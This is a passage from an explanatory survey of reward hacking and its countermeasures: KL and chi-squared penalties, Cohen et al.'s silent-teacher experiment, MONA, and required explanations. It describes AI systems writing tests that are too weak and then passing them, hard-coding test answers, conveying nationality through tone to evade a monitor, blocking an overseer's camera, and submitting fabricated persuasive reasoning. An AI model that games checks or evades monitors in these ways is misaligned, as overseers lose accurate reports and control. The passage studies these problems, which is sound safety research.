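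If the errors are heavy-tailed, a model can get an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence from the base model, while being no more useful. Suppose the base model's chance of a reward above t is 1/t³, so it gets a reward above 1,000 once in a billion responses. A model that does so once in 100 responses has an average reward about 10 higher, with a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. A second model can get the same increase from rewards above a million once in 100,000 responses, with a divergence of only about 0.0003 nats. The second model is almost indistinguishable from the base model, because 99,999 of every 100,000 responses are normal.

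A maximum reward prevents this but can cause other problems. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading agent, which would have no reason to consider very large gains or losses if its reward had a limit. A maximum also does not prevent exploits that earn an ordinary passing score.

The theory is more encouraging for light-tailed errors. If they are also unrelated to the true value, weakening the penalty keeps improving the responses. To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that the rewards looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text that one of the models overrated. Using the best text they found in 1% of responses would have required over 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

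This makes the worst case look unlikely for those two models, though the search covered only a tiny share of possible texts. The KL penalty may still not be enough, because errors are probably related to true value in practice. Kwa and colleagues cite experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which quality eventually fell as models were optimised harder against a reward model.

### A reference that is only a guess about people

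The base model only approximates human behaviour. Suppose trusted people would never take a certain action, but a model of them gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000 because the data cannot rule that action out. A system that copies the model exactly has a KL divergence of zero from the model but an infinite KL divergence from the people.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this problem is worst in unfamiliar situations. The paper analyses an ideal predictor that considers every explanation a computer could express and favours short ones. When something unprecedented happens, this predictor still gives some probability to people switching to a simple new behaviour. If the reward and the event are both simple to describe, a system can therefore pursue nearly the maximum reward while staying close to the predictor. How far the system must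 diverge from the predictor to do this does not depend directly on how much human behaviour the predictor has seen. More data makes the remaining unprecedented events more complicated to describe, but only extremely slowly.

In one experiment, the team trained a language model to play a teacher. The reward was another model's rating of how positive the student's replies sounded, and the base model, Mixtral, also played the student. Each conversation had a fixed limit on the teacher's KL divergence from the base model. With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, because once the conversation had fallen silent, the base model also gave silence a high probability.

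With a budget of 10 nats, the teacher still used most of it to become silent, though it succeeded less often. That budget is barely more than the 9.2 nats needed to always make a single 1-in-10,000 move. Cohen and colleagues point out that a divergence of 10 nats corresponds roughly to behaviour found in one conversation in 22,000, and they doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly ignore a student. So the trained teacher probably diverged more from real people than from the model of them.

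The experiment shows that a fairly small divergence budget can allow a simple and very unhelpful behaviour, though it does not confirm the theorem, which concerns an ideal predictor. Divergence per word can also be misleading. In longer conversations the same budget allowed less divergence per word, but silence was at least as common.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference. It takes all the models of human behaviour that remain plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If these probabilities add up to less than 1, the remainder is the probability of asking a person for help. A system that stays close to this reference will, with high probability, stay at least as close to real people's behaviour. When they wrote, nobody knew how to build the reference efficiently, and they concede that it could limit superhuman performance.

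The case for a human-like reference also depends on imitation being safe. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) examines and rejects six arguments that a very advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction.

### Penalties on the situations a system reaches

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan penalise a system for reaching situations that a base policy rarely reaches. They assume that the score and the true goal have a correlation of r in the situations the base policy visits, and that the new policy does nothing the base policy never does. They then prove that

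$$G_{true} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(G_{score} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Each G is an improvement over the base policy, measured in standard deviations. To calculate χ², one divides the new policy's frequency for each combination of situation and action by the base policy's, averages these ratios over what the new policy does, and subtracts 1. If the right-hand side is above zero, the new policy must do better than the base policy on the true goal.

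The table gives the true reward (higher is better) in five tasks. The traffic, epidemic and insulin tasks are simulations, and in the last task a robot waters tomatoes on a small grid.

| Task | No penalty | Base policy | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on the true goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −57.4 | −2.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −0.9 |
| Epidemic | −29.6 | −12.3 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.7 |
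| Insulin (thousands) | −599 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 9.2 | 16.4 | 16.8 | 16.9 | Not tested |
| Tomatoes | 2.4 | 5.9 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 8.5 |

Without a penalty, every system did much worse than its base policy. The penalty on actions prevented this but did not really improve results in the epidemic and insulin tasks. The χ² penalty on situations improved on the base policy every time. For a chatbot that gives single replies, penalising situations is equivalent to penalising actions, so the small difference in that row comes from using χ² instead of KL.

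These results are for the best penalty strength in each task, which a designer would find hard to choose without measuring the true goal. In the epidemic task, the system trained on the true goal did far better than any of the penalised ones, which shows how much performance can be lost by using a penalty.

The χ² penalty is especially large for rare actions. In a one-step task, always making a move that the base policy makes once in 10,000 times gives a χ² of 9,999. Even with a correlation of 0.9, the formula then guarantees an improvement only if the score rises by more than about 44 standard deviations. In a longer game, the penalty also covers the positions that follow the move, since the base policy rarely reaches those either.

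In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) consider this method weak protection against the worst case. They train a system to do as well as possible under the least favourable true goal that fits the assumed correlation. In five test environments, their systems did better in the worst case than those trained with the earlier method. Their approach is even more pessimistic about situations that the reference never reaches. The correlation does not constrain the true goal there, so the worst possible goal can make those situations arbitrarily bad.

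### MONA and the overseer's foresight

Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, propose rewarding steps that an overseer expects to be useful, rather than steps that look familiar. Their method, *Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (MONA), is meant to prevent exploits that take several steps, such as weakening a test and then passing it. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it rewards an early step for the high scores that come later. MONA rewards each step only for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be. The overseer judges this without seeing what happens afterwards.

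A step can therefore be completely new and still earn a reward, as long as the overseer can see in advance why it should help. A system that weakens a test gains nothing from the easy pass that follows, so it has no incentive to weaken the test unless the overseer approves that step.

The team compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments:

- A language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but far too simple. Its measured score was higher than with MONA, but its code did worse on a separate set of good tests.
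- A language model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. By design, nationality predicted the right decision perfectly. Ordinary training produced summaries that never mentioned nationality but described identical finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality.
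- An agent on a small grid was supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would end the task. With ordinary training, it blocked the camera with one box and pushed both in. With MONA, it did not.

The overseer's independence from outcomes proved essential. In one version of the loan task, the researchers based approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model later made. The model then learned to influence that copy through the tone of its summary, and the exploit returned.

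MONA does not prevent exploits that take a single step, such as code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Each step therefore has to be small enough for an overseer to evaluate. Farquhar and colleagues also accept that the system will miss good strategies nobody can foresee. They write that Move 37 would be difficult or impossible to reach with MONA, although giving up that move would have done AlphaGo little harm.

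MONA can still exceed human performance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer accurately predicts how well an expert would do after each possible step, the resulting system does at least as well as the expert. It can do better because it always picks the best step, and the expert may not. In January 2025 they did not recommend MONA for existing systems, because the possible harm was still limited and developers could detect and correct most exploits.

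### Requiring an explanation

A developer could allow any solution, however strange, if the system can explain why it works. This rule would reject fewer good ideas than a penalty on unfamiliarity. The chess grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves came to appreciate some they would not have played, and an overseer using MONA might similarly approve an unfamiliar action after hearing the reasons for it.

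But the system then submits the explanation for evaluation too, and can use it to exploit the person who reads it. Farquhar and colleagues warn that letting an agent argue for its action can make single-step exploits more likely. Wang and colleagues describe fabricated reasoning as an exploit in its own right, since a flawed evaluator may give a made-up argument the same score as a valid proof.

Rewarding good explanations during training can make them less informative about whether a solution is an exploit. If reviewers accept 90% of the explanations for genuine solutions and 30% of those for exploits, acceptance lowers a 10% probability of an exploit to 3.6%. If training makes the false explanations persuasive enough that reviewers accept 80% of them, acceptance lowers the probability only to 9%.

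An explanation is more useful if people can check it without trusting the system. AlphaDev's algorithm can skip a comparison because an earlier step has already put two of the numbers in order, a short explanation that anyone can verify. The physicists who studied Urania's detector layouts could also check their explanations against known physics. But they gave up half the sensitivity of one layout to get a version they could explain, so getting a sound explanation may mean accepting worse performance.

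A strict rule would also have excluded Alpöge's first proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody could explain from beginning to end when volunteers verified it. It makes more sense to require an explanation only when there is no reliable test, such as a proof checker.

### Exploits that look ordinary

A penalty on strangeness does little to prevent exploits that people might commit themselves. Suppose that in one task in 1,000, human programmers write code that merely recognises the test inputs. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can make such code up to 100 times as likely, so it could write it in up to 10% of tasks.

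The KL penalty can even favour such an exploit over a genuine discovery. If the base model produces the exploit once in 100 attempts and the discovery once in 10,000, and both earn the same reward, the best policy under the penalty produces the exploit 100 times as often. The discovery's reward must be about 4.6β higher for the two to be equally likely.

Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria to multiply. In their loan experiment, the monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and the model learned to convey it through tone. But the model also hid nationality when they accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded mentions of it. They think the model already tended to avoid the subject before training. The experiment therefore shows that an exploit can look ordinary, but not that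 the penalty caused this one to look ordinary.

Supporters of a penalty can reply that ordinary-looking exploits tend to be less dangerous, because people already know their effects and have some protection against them. This is reasonable for a programmer's shortcut, but less so when a system repeats the shortcut in thousands of programs a day. The quantilizer limits expected harm per decision, so the total still grows with the number of decisions.

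Another reply is to combine the penalty with checks that do not depend on how a solution looks. In the loan task, the researchers exposed the exploit by changing only the applicant's nationality. The ordinarily trained model then did much worse, although the monitor had flagged nothing in its summaries.

Developers can also use strangeness to choose which solutions people examine, without making it part of the reward. The system then gets no direct reward for looking ordinary. There is still some selection for looking ordinary if developers retrain the system whenever a reviewer finds an exploit, because the exploits that reviewers miss survive.
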